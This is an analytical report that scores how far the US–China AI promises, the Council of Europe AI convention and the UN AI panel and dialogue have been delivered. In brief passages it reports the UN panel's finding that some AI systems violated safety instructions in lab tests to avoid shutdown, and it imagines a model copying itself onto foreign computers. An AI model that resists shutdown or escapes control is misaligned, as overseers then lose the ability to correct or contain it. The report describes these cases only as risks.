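In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan argued that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there". He did not claim that the statement had removed a danger. His concern was the long-term risk of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on anything in either field. An obvious principle was a good place to begin because neither side had to give anything up. Sullivan also distinguished risk reduction work like this, which helps countries avoid mistakes and miscalculation, from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them.

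That is a sensible defence, and it means judging the Lima sentence by whether harder agreements followed rather than by compliance. Sullivan avoided predicting any such agreements. When asked whether the outgoing team had assurances that Donald Trump would carry out the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not."

The next US–China agreement on AI came eighteen months after Lima. The 2026 promises go further, as one would set up a working channel and another would cover military decisions beyond nuclear use. But a different American president made them, a different department led the talks, and they grew out of trade negotiations. Xi led China both times, and Chinese officials who had already approved wording on human control may have found it easier to approve similar wording again. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

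### What happened to the principle under Trump

Congress put a version of the principle into law in December 2024, in the annual defence act. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, US policy is that the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to the position Biden and Xi had just taken.

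The section is weaker than the October 2024 framework in two ways. First, it is a statement of policy, with no reporting duty or penalty. Second, it protects the execution of the president's decision and the checking of orders, but not the information the president uses to make that decision.

In June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The framework containing the nuclear ban accompanied NSM-25, so it almost certainly lapsed too. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons.

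The memorandum's closest substitutes for an explicit nuclear rule are general. AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where controllable means that people can monitor a system and correct it as needed. The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to update its directive on autonomy in weapons so that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals. These provisions keep people in authority over AI systems but don't reserve any particular decision for a person. The White House also had to issue a classified annex within the same 90 days, which could contain an explicit nuclear rule without the public knowing.

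Specialists disagree about the memorandum as a whole. The privacy group EPIC titled its analysis *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a turn towards caution after the administration had largely left AI companies alone. Jack Shanahan, a former Pentagon AI official, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum was not "a dramatic break". The restraints Klare lists concern testing, domestic surveillance and contractors who set their own terms, so they do not show what happened to the nuclear rule.

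The principle appears to have survived in American law but lost its most explicit form in presidential policy. NSPM-11 left section 1638 in place because a memorandum cannot repeal a statute. Congress may yet add to the statute. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved new rules, but they need more than a committee vote to become law. Actual launch procedures are very unlikely to have changed. Judged by published policy, however, US follow-through on the Lima promise has weakened slightly.

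China's leader did not change, so the promise did not need to be renewed to stand. None of the Chinese accounts from Lima links it to a domestic law or military regulation. Repeating the principle later at the UN or in a policy paper would confirm that Beijing had not dropped it, but a published rule for China's own forces would be much better evidence of follow-through.

### From a trade meeting to an incident channel

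The first US–China promise of 2026 was to hold a dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Officials from both sides discussed AI during trade consultations in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, calls the exchanges in those consultations candid, in-depth and constructive.

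At that meeting, held in Manhattan on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the proposal left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. Leaving out export controls was probably wise, because the two governments had argued about them for years and the alert system didn't depend on resolving that dispute.

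Within a week, both governments had announced a channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) nevertheless states that the presidents' two-day summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. Both descriptions can be right, because the governments issued separate statements instead of signing one text. Separate statements are weaker than a signed text, but each government endorsed the channel. In that respect, the September promises are firmer than anything else the two governments agreed on AI that year.

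Running the talks through trade officials has advantages. Bessent's team was already meeting its Chinese counterparts regularly and had the attention of both presidents. But a treasury does not test AI models or respond to cyberattacks, so other agencies would have to be involved for a warning to be useful. A tariff dispute could also interrupt the AI talks.

### The channel and the November exchange

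As of 10 November, the channel was still a plan. Bessent said at a gala in New York that the two countries would set up a way to send rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He added that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight.

A week later, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, but "serious" had no public definition.

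The definition matters because warning a rival can reveal sensitive information. Suppose an American company finds that an experimental model has copied itself onto computers at a Chinese university. If the US government calls within the hour, China can disconnect the machines, but it also learns that an American company has lost control of a powerful model, and roughly where to find a copy. If the US government waits a week to confirm the facts, the warning may be useless. Officials who have agreed beforehand on what triggers a call don't have to make that choice under pressure.

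US policy comes close to defining an AI incident in NSPM-11, but the definition is too broad for a US–China channel. Under NSPM-11, incident response covers "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", whether intentional or not. A slow chatbot could therefore count as an incident, and if every such case were reported through the channel, the recipients would soon ignore the reports.

An established communication line may still go unanswered. China suspended several military channels with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. At Lima, both sides welcomed the resumption of high-level military communications, according to the White House readout. Coders should therefore require both named contact points and a successful test call before scoring the AI channel as delivered.

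The other September promise was to hold a further exchange in November. The talks were still to come on 17 November, the date of the last firm evidence, so it remains unsettled whether officials held a separate exchange before the month ended. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) gives the White House deadline for this "high-level exchange" as "by November", which could strictly mean before 1 November. On that reading, the two governments had already missed it when Bessent spoke in New York. Most people would allow until the end of the month, as the Chinese wording clearly does.

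Trump and Xi themselves met in Shenzhen on 19 November, 11 days before the deadline, and, by Bessent's account, talked about military AI. Counting this as the promised high-level exchange on AI's risks and benefits seems too generous. The September statements described the exchange as the next step in a dialogue between officials, and a few minutes in a summit on many subjects is a poor substitute. But a coder who had not written the test in advance would be very tempted to count it.

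### The Shenzhen understanding

In his television interview, Bessent did not make clear whether the Shenzhen understanding covers every military decision made with AI or only major operations. To score the understanding as an agreement between two governments, a coder would need to compare China's own wording with Bessent's, as is possible for Lima. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

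The presidents' Shenzhen sentence covers far more military activity than their Lima one, but it calls only for humans to be *involved*, whereas in Lima they wanted humans to have *control* over one kind of decision. An officer who chooses each target is involved, and so is one who approves a list of 200 targets drawn up by a machine. Even an officer who switches on an autonomous system in the morning and reads its report in the evening is arguably involved. The word "major" weakens the promise further, because each military would decide for itself which operations are major.

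A nuclear strike is a major military operation by any definition, so if Bessent's account is right, Trump and Xi covered the use of nuclear weapons in Shenzhen, as Biden and Xi had in Lima. This is some evidence that the Lima principle outlasted Biden's presidency, though requiring human involvement is weaker than requiring human control.

Washington's conduct earlier in the year suggests that it would resist limits on military AI set by others. Klare reports that during contract talks in February, Anthropic asked the Pentagon not to use its Claude models to govern autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, and declared the company a supply chain risk. The dispute was about who sets the rules, not directly about whether humans should be involved, so it doesn't contradict the Shenzhen understanding. But it makes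 it hard to imagine the Pentagon accepting Chinese inspectors.

### Military AI texts with more countries

Wider agreements on military AI have gradually lost the support of the United States and China. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. That same month the Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit on responsible AI in the military domain, where both the United States and China supported a general call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed document that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not, although it agreed to a similar principle with Biden two months later. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries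 present signed the final text, and neither the United States nor China did. The two governments seem more willing to make such promises to each other than in multilateral agreements, so their support for multilateral texts may be a poor guide to what they will agree bilaterally.

### Scores

The scores below are as of December 2026, except the one for the November exchange, which is based on the evidence available on 17 November. A dated account of the talks from either government would settle how to score it. The texts set no deadline for the incident channel, so the table uses one year from the announcement. The dialogue promised in May counts as delivered because officials held AI talks in September, though a stricter coder might require a meeting separate from the trade consultations.

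| Promise | Who made it | Deadline or scoring date | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | US and China | Continuing | Behavioural constraint | Not observable |
| Develop military AI prudently and responsibly | US and China | Continuing | Unlabelled | Not observable |
| Hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments | US and China | None given; scored at the September talks | Output | Delivered |
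| Hold a further high-level exchange on AI | US and China | 30 November 2026; scored at 17 November | Output | Not yet due |
| Set up a channel for AI incidents | US and China | None given; to be scored in September 2027 | Output | Not yet due |
| Keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI | US and China, by an American account | Continuing | Behavioural constraint | Not observable; doubtful as an accord |

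## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe's convention is much easier to track than the US–China promises, because a country joins it by depositing a document with the organisation's Secretary General, who must notify the other signatories. Twenty countries and the EU have signed, but only the EU is recorded as having ratified it, so the first binding treaty on AI is not yet in force.

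### What a party has to do

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the convention for signature in Vilnius. It has 36 articles. Each party must put seven principles into practice: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The other main duties concern remedies, risk assessment and supervision.

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit, and the system turns down a woman's claim. If her country is a party to the convention, it must require officials to document the system and give her enough information to contest the decision. She must also be able to complain to an authority. The country's rules must provide for assessing how such a system could affect people's rights and, where appropriate, for testing it before use. An independent body with adequate powers and resources must oversee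 compliance.

Some of the convention's duties are weaker than others. A party "shall ensure" that people seriously affected by an AI system have procedural safeguards, but it need only "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine. It must also "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, so a government that considers a ban and decides against it has complied.

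Parties must report on their work to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining the convention and periodically after that. Government representatives at the conference can make recommendations but can't impose fines. The convention creates no court, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

The convention gives people much less protection when an intelligence service uses AI to flag them as threats, because a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. National defence is outside the convention. So is research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. The research exemption means the convention does little to regulate the training of the most powerful models, which was a central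 concern at Bletchley and Seoul.

### The choice over private companies

Each party must address the risks that companies create with AI, either by applying the convention's principles and duties to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". If a private bank uses AI to refuse someone a loan, that person's rights under the convention therefore depend on which option their government chose. A party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can amend the declaration at any time.

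Only three of the 21 signatories have declared a choice, according to the Dutch government's treaty record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Overheid.nl). Norway's one-sentence declaration commits it to applying the principles and duties to companies.

Ukraine chose the other option in May 2025, declaring that it would take other appropriate measures on private entities, consistent with the convention's object and purpose. The declaration adds little to the treaty's own wording and names no law, regulator or date. A coder could not test this commitment until Ukraine specified the measures.

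The EU chose the stronger option when it ratified. It will apply the principles and duties to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, mainly through its AI Act. The Act's requirements are public, so this declaration is much easier to check than Ukraine's. But the EU promised nothing new by choosing this option. It had adopted the Act before it signed the convention, and its decision to sign, quoted in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025), provides for the convention to be implemented "exclusively through" the Act and other relevant EU law.

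The other 18 signatories can wait until they ratify. The American choice would matter most, given how many leading developers it would cover.

### What is still missing

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification on 15 May 2026 counts as one of the five, but the EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from member states.

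If Norway, Britain, Canada and Japan all ratified on 15 January 2027, the convention would have five ratifications but only two from member states, so it would not enter into force. If San Marino then ratified on 3 May, the three-month period would end on 3 August and the convention would take effect on 1 September. The wait after the decisive ratification would be three to four months, whatever the date. For the convention to be in force by the end of 2027, that ratification must come by 31 August.

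The latest official count is from September 2026, when the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reported 21 signatures and mentioned no ratification except the EU's. If the EU's was the only ratification by 5 September, the convention cannot be in force in early December. One or two countries may have ratified since, but even four more ratifications later in September would have brought it into force only on 1 January 2027.

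Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe members, enough to supply the three ratifications needed from member states. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so they can't contribute unless they sign first. The Council of Europe has 19 members outside the EU, and all have signed except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. Further European signatures would therefore add little, and progress depends on ratification by countries that have already signed.

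Switzerland has the clearest public plan to ratify. Its government announced in *AI regulation* (2025) that it intended to ratify the convention and change Swiss law accordingly. The Federal Chancellery gave the end of 2026 as the target for consulting on a bill, but the Federal Office of Communications now gives spring 2027. Parliament would then have to debate the bill, so ratification before 2028 looks unlikely.

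Other countries could ratify the convention before Switzerland does. Norway has already decided how it will treat companies, and small states such as Andorra and San Marino may find ratification simpler. Moldova is consulting on an AI law until 8 December 2026, according to Moldpres' *MDED propune cadrul legal privind utilizarea inteligenței artificiale*, but the law would not take effect until 2028. The government presents the law as part of Moldova's preparations to join the EU, so it is weak evidence that Moldova will soon ratify the convention.

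Ratification can be slow even where no new law is needed. The EU took 20 months to ratify the convention after signing it, although the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026) records a vote of 455 to 101 in favour, with 74 abstentions, in March 2026.

### How long earlier conventions took

Three well-known Council of Europe conventions took between two and a half and five years to enter into force. Durations are rounded to the nearest month, and the figure for the AI convention runs to 5 December 2026.

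| Convention | Opened for signature | Ratifications required | Entry into force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 28 January 1981 | 5 member states | 1 October 1985 | 56 |
| Cybercrime | 23 November 2001 | 5, including 3 member states | 1 July 2004 | 31 |
| Violence against women | 11 May 2011 | 10, including 8 member states | 1 August 2014 | 39 |
| AI | 5 September 2024 | 5, including 3 member states | Not in force | 27 so far |

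The cybercrime convention is the closest comparison because it had the same threshold. After 27 months, Albania, Croatia, Estonia and Hungary had ratified it, and Lithuania became the fifth less than a month later. To match that pace, the AI convention would need four more ratifications before the end of December 2026, which would bring it into force on 1 April 2027.

EU enlargement has also made the threshold harder to reach. Four of the five countries that brought the cybercrime convention into force are now in the EU. The EU's single ratification of the AI convention covers all four, and it doesn't count towards the three required from Council of Europe member states. The time earlier conventions took to enter into force may therefore be a slightly optimistic guide. The sample is also selective, since all three conventions entered into force and the table doesn't show how often a convention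 stalls.

### False reports that the treaty was in force

A forecaster searching the web in late 2025 could easily have concluded that the convention was already in force. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) described the opening for signature on the website of BABL AI, an AI auditing company. An update above the original story, dated August 2025, states that the convention had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. It lists Britain, France, Norway and Moldova among the countries that had ratified.

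None of the four had ratified the convention, and France had not signed it. Stoyanova, writing after Uruguay signed that September, recorded that no state had ratified it. The 1 November date probably made the update more believable, because a fifth ratification in July would have brought the convention into force on that day.

*Global Artificial Intelligence Treaty Ratification* (2026), a web page with no named author, went further the following March, claiming that more than 30 countries had ratified the convention and that the US Senate had approved it. Thirty ratifications were impossible because the convention had 19 signatories at the time, and other countries can join only by invitation after it enters into force.

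Other errors are more innocent. Digi.no's *Norge har signert juridisk bindende KI-traktat* told Norwegian readers in 2024 that 57 countries were behind the convention and that the EU countries had signed it. Fifty-seven countries had negotiated the text, but only nine signed on the first day, and the EU signed as a body. A Council of Europe leaflet can also mislead, because it lists "all G7 members" among the signatories. France, Germany and Italy are signatories only if the EU's signature counts as theirs.

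A forecasting question on whether the convention would enter into force by the end of 2025 might have accepted "credible media reports" as proof. Someone could then have submitted the BABL AI page, and a hurried administrator might have wrongly resolved the question as "yes". A forecaster who had correctly given it a 2 percent chance would have scored very badly.

The question should instead name the register kept by the Council of Europe's Treaty Office and give the treaty's number, 225. A country ratifies by depositing its document with the Secretary General, so the register is the primary record and every other source is a copy. Overheid.nl is a good copy, but it didn't add the EU's ratification of 15 May until 3 June, which could matter for a question with a deadline at the end of May.

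### Is the treaty worth much?

The Council of Europe presents the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Supporters can reasonably argue that this makes it more durable than a summit declaration. A new government can ignore a declaration signed by its predecessor, but to leave the treaty it would have to withdraw formally, with at least three months' notice. The treaty could also set a minimum standard. If the EU weakened its AI Act, it would still have to meet its obligations to the other parties under the convention.

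The general wording was partly deliberate. According to Stoyanova, a 2020 feasibility study gave three reasons for a framework convention, which sets broad principles and leaves the details to each state: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules could hold back innovation. Stoyanova argues that abstract duties need not be weak, and that the principles could help develop human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights often refers to other treaties when it interprets its own, so a judge might use the AI convention to decide what a fair automated decision requires.

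But Stoyanova also concludes from the drafts that negotiators weakened protection, partly by regulating companies only indirectly. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly approved the draft unanimously in April 2024 but regretted its unequal treatment of public bodies and companies, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. The Assembly urged member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratify it, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports.

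Critics have a good case, based on the treaty's wording, that it requires little beyond existing law. Under most articles, parties must "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing measures can be enough. A party must provide remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" and in a way consistent with its domestic legal system. A country that already met its human rights obligations might need to add little more than an oversight body and a periodic report.

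The critics seem right about the EU, which ratified on the basis of laws it already had. Switzerland is a better example for supporters, because its government is drafting rules on transparency, data protection, discrimination, supervision and risk assessment specifically to implement the convention. Some of the Swiss measures may still be non-binding. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) describes a meeting about implementation that focused on voluntary commitments by industry, codes of ethics and standards.

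The countries with the least to change can usually ratify fastest, so a quick series of ratifications would be poor evidence that the treaty had changed how anyone used AI, even though it would bring the treaty into force.

### Scores

The scores below are as of December 2026 and use the ratification count from September. Ratification has no row because the signatories have no deadline for it, so the convention should not be scored as "not delivered" just because it is 27 months old and not in force. The first promise counts as a behavioural constraint because a public authority would have to change or abandon a system that violated people's rights, though existing law in many countries already requires that.

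| Promise | Who made it | Deadline or scoring date | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Parties | Continuing from entry into force | Behavioural constraint | Not yet due |
| Declare how the convention will apply to companies | EU, Norway and Ukraine | Ratification at the latest | Output | Delivered |
| Declare how the convention will apply to companies | The other 18 signatories | Ratification at the latest | Output | Not yet due |
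| Set up or designate independent oversight | Parties | Entry into force | Output | Not yet due |
| Report to the Conference of the Parties | Parties | Two years after becoming a party | Output | Not yet due |

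## The UN resolutions, scientific panel and global dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, which it could do without any country's ratification. Just over ten months later, the panel had 40 members and had published a report. The Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024, which ask governments to act, are much harder to follow up.

### Texts that urge and texts that create

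The United States led the first resolution, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, in March 2024. That July, China led the second, on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries get the skills, data and computing power to use and develop AI. Both resolutions urge governments to act but do not require them to.

Much of the Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly adopted that September, is aspirational, but in it governments also decided to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance, and asked the UN Secretary-General for a report on ways to pay for capacity-building.

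Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set out the details of the panel and the dialogue eleven months later. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and present it at the dialogue, a yearly meeting of up to two days. The remit of both bodies excludes military AI, and therefore the subjects of the Lima and Shenzhen promises.

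### What the Assembly ordered and what happened

| Requirement | What happened |
|---|---|
| Launch the dialogue during the Assembly's high-level week in 2025 | Launched on 25 September 2025 |
| Hold an open call and recommend 40 members | More than 2,600 candidates; the Secretary-General recommended 40 |
| Appoint the members | Appointed in February 2026 |
| Elect co-chairs from a developed and a developing country | Yoshua Bengio (Canada) and Maria Ressa (Philippines) |
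| Present an annual report at the dialogue | Preliminary report published on 1 July 2026 and presented on 6 July |
| Meet in Geneva in 2026 | 6–7 July 2026 |
| Draft a co-chairs' summary | Published after the meeting |
| Meet in New York in 2027 | Planned for 3–4 May 2027 |

The appointments caused the first open dispute. The Assembly had adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, but the United States requested one on the list of panel members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to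 the Russian nominee over alleged links to a state-owned bank.

The United States could not block the list of panel members because the Assembly decides by majority. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel even though their government voted against the list.

"Delivered" seems the right code for the annual report, as with the interim report promised at Bletchley, because the panel presented a substantial document on time. A strict coder might question whether a "preliminary" report counts as an annual one. The panel had first met only in March, and when the report came out, the United Nations (2026) described it as preceding the panel's "first comprehensive report in 2027".

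### What the report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It cites one study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Developers lack reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems, and in laboratory tests some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

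A second theme is the concentration of computing power and expertise. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel argues that access to AI tools doesn't close the gap between countries, because those without expertise still can't influence how companies develop the tools.

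Language is another source of inequality. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

The panel can't yet say whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies, or how much AI raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. It counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary commitments, but found little evidence on whether they work in practice. The panel therefore can't yet be cited on the effects of AI accords, though it plans a separate brief on governance instruments.

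The report makes no policy recommendations because the resolution requires it to be non-prescriptive. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence. The scientific report promised at Bletchley has the same restriction, which made it easier for rival governments to support.

The panel comes close to giving advice in one place, where it writes that "more sustained processes are needed" for discussions between developers, governments and scientists, and calls a UN platform "one promising option". That may well be right, but the UN created and hosts the panel, so the panel is not a fully disinterested source on this point.

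### How many people went to Geneva

Published attendance figures for the dialogue range from 2,200 to more than 4,200. The lowest is in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an account of an event at which the co-chairs spoke. The United Nations' *FAQ* gives over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia told reporters on the opening day that there were more than 4,000 participants, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200.

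| Source | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, after the event | Over 3,000 | 163 |
| Tammsaar, on the first day | More than 4,000 | About 170 (transcript unclear) |
| EEAS | Over 4,200 | More than 170 |
| Global Network Initiative | 2,200 | Over 100 |

None of these sources explains the differences. Tammsaar spoke before the meeting was over, so the higher figures probably count people who registered, including some who never came. The 2,200 may be an early count or exclude some category of participant. It is hard to reconcile with 163 delegations, unless "over 100" was cautious wording.

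The UN's later figures are the best ones to use, and they match those in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. By those figures, 84 percent of the UN's 193 members took part. Statements that all 193 sat at the same table refer to the countries invited. The resolution sets no attendance target, so the choice of figure doesn't affect the score.

### A summary that commits nobody

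The co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence". They wrote that AI has great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity, that gaps in infrastructure and skills persist, that human rights and children need protection throughout the life of an AI system, and that nobody can govern AI alone. Probably no government would object to any of these points. The UN describes the findings as the co-chairs' own observations and "not a negotiated outcome document".

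CADE's use of "finally" suggests that people following the process had expected the summary sooner. But the resolution sets no deadline for it, so a coder could not score it as late.

The dialogue also had a Partnerships Hub, a website where governments and organisations could present their projects. By the time of the meeting, it listed more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives. Co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador told reporters that the hub contained initiatives "that are already happening", so the total is poor evidence of what the dialogue itself brought about.

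### What states did under the 2024 resolutions

There appears to be no public country-by-country record of what governments did in response to either 2024 resolution. Resolution 79/325 recalls both in its opening paragraphs but doesn't assess their results.

Governments and companies have acted in ways that fit the two texts. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise suggested that China had built capacity abroad more through open-source models than through diplomatic commitments. These models help developers abroad, since someone in Nairobi, for example, can adapt one without paying for the original training. But Alibaba was already releasing its Qwen models in 2023, before China's resolution existed, and Chinese companies have commercial reasons to want foreign users.

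The best-documented promise was to write a report on financing. The Compact asked the Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways of financing AI capacity-building before the Assembly's 79th session ended in September 2025. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* gives the report's date as 2 July 2025. The United Nations' online tracker, *Objective 5.9*, marks the task as completed, though completing it did not require any government to contribute anything.

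At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global AI fund and said, "Our target is $3 billion" (UN News, 2026). This was a fundraising target, not a pledge from any state. When a journalist in Geneva asked in July how large the fund would be, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said she could not speak about numbers. She expected the fund to exist before the New York meeting in May 2027. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will probably have to raise most of the money.

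A smaller scheme, a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building, has got a little further. The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for it by July. A government can quickly nominate an existing university department, so evidence of delivery would be people trained or computing time provided.

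### Is the panel independent?

While designing the panel, governments disagreed about how independent it should be. The bloc of developing countries wanted governments to have a channel for guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating experts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Richer countries strongly opposed any such channel. Under the final text, governments can nominate candidates and comment in the Assembly on the panel's work, but they don't approve its reports.

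Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report leaves unresolved how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Britain had raised a related point in February, when it urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

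The report describes some safeguards. Members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and the staff who help with drafting are answerable to the panel on substance. But a UN under-secretary-general coordinates the secretariat, and all nine rapporteurs come from UN bodies. The report mentions a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, but does not explain how the members settled disagreements. They affirm "broad" agreement with the findings, and none has to endorse every point. Bengio has the final say over the International AI Safety Report, but the panel's report does not say he has the same power over it.

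Company ties are another concern, because candidates had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests but the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that one member, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud. The panel's report calls Alibaba's Qwen models "highly competitive". Most specialists would agree with that description, and there is no sign of anything improper, but publishing the disclosures would let readers judge such cases for themselves.

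The critics have shown that the panel should explain its procedures better, but not that anyone has influenced its findings. A report written in about three months was likely to include little detail about them. The short timeline will not excuse the same gap in the 2027 report.

### The United States, China and a rival organisation

American policy at the UN changed sharply in two years. The Biden administration sponsored the March 2024 resolution. The Trump administration let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote. At the same meeting, it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Because it was evidently willing to vote alone that day, its silence on the AI text looked like acceptance. Six months later, however, it voted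 against the panel's members. For forecasters, a lack of opposition to a UN text therefore isn't reliable evidence of support.

A senior adviser from the White House science office represented the United States in Geneva and spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce global inequality. It had already urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

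China is also building its own institution. On 16 July 2026, nine days after the dialogue closed, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Guterres attended the ceremony. This agreement almost certainly accounts for the partnerships with 28 nations that the table of thirteen accords leaves out. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) calls the agreement a treaty, but unlike the Council of Europe's convention, the agreement founds an organisation rather than setting rules for the use of AI.

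Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion dismissed WAICO as more about optics than clear commitments. They also said few African countries had joined, which is hard to reconcile with TNW's report that ten of the 29 founding members are African. Their criticism about commitments is stronger, because a signed agreement does little more than announce an organisation until it has a budget, staff and a programme of work.

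### How long the UN bodies will last

The panel's members serve until 11 February 2029, long enough for two more annual reports. The dialogue has only one more meeting scheduled, in New York. The participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues said the dialogue was mandated to meet only once more, but the UN calls it a recurring annual event.

Both readings have some support in resolution 79/325. The Assembly decided to hold the dialogue "annually", alternating between Geneva and New York, and named venues only for 2026 and 2027. The resolution also allows it to consider whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. (The review comes after the May meeting, though Tanner and colleagues say the two coincide.) A government that wanted to end the dialogue could argue that it lapses unless the Assembly renews it, while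 the dialogue's supporters could answer that "annually" has no end date.

A third meeting of the dialogue is more likely than not, given the 117 votes for the panel. Without the dialogue, the panel would also have no meeting at which to present its 2028 report. Lack of money may be a bigger threat than American opposition. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies within existing resources, and the panel's secretariat acknowledges that the panel couldn't have done its work without contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

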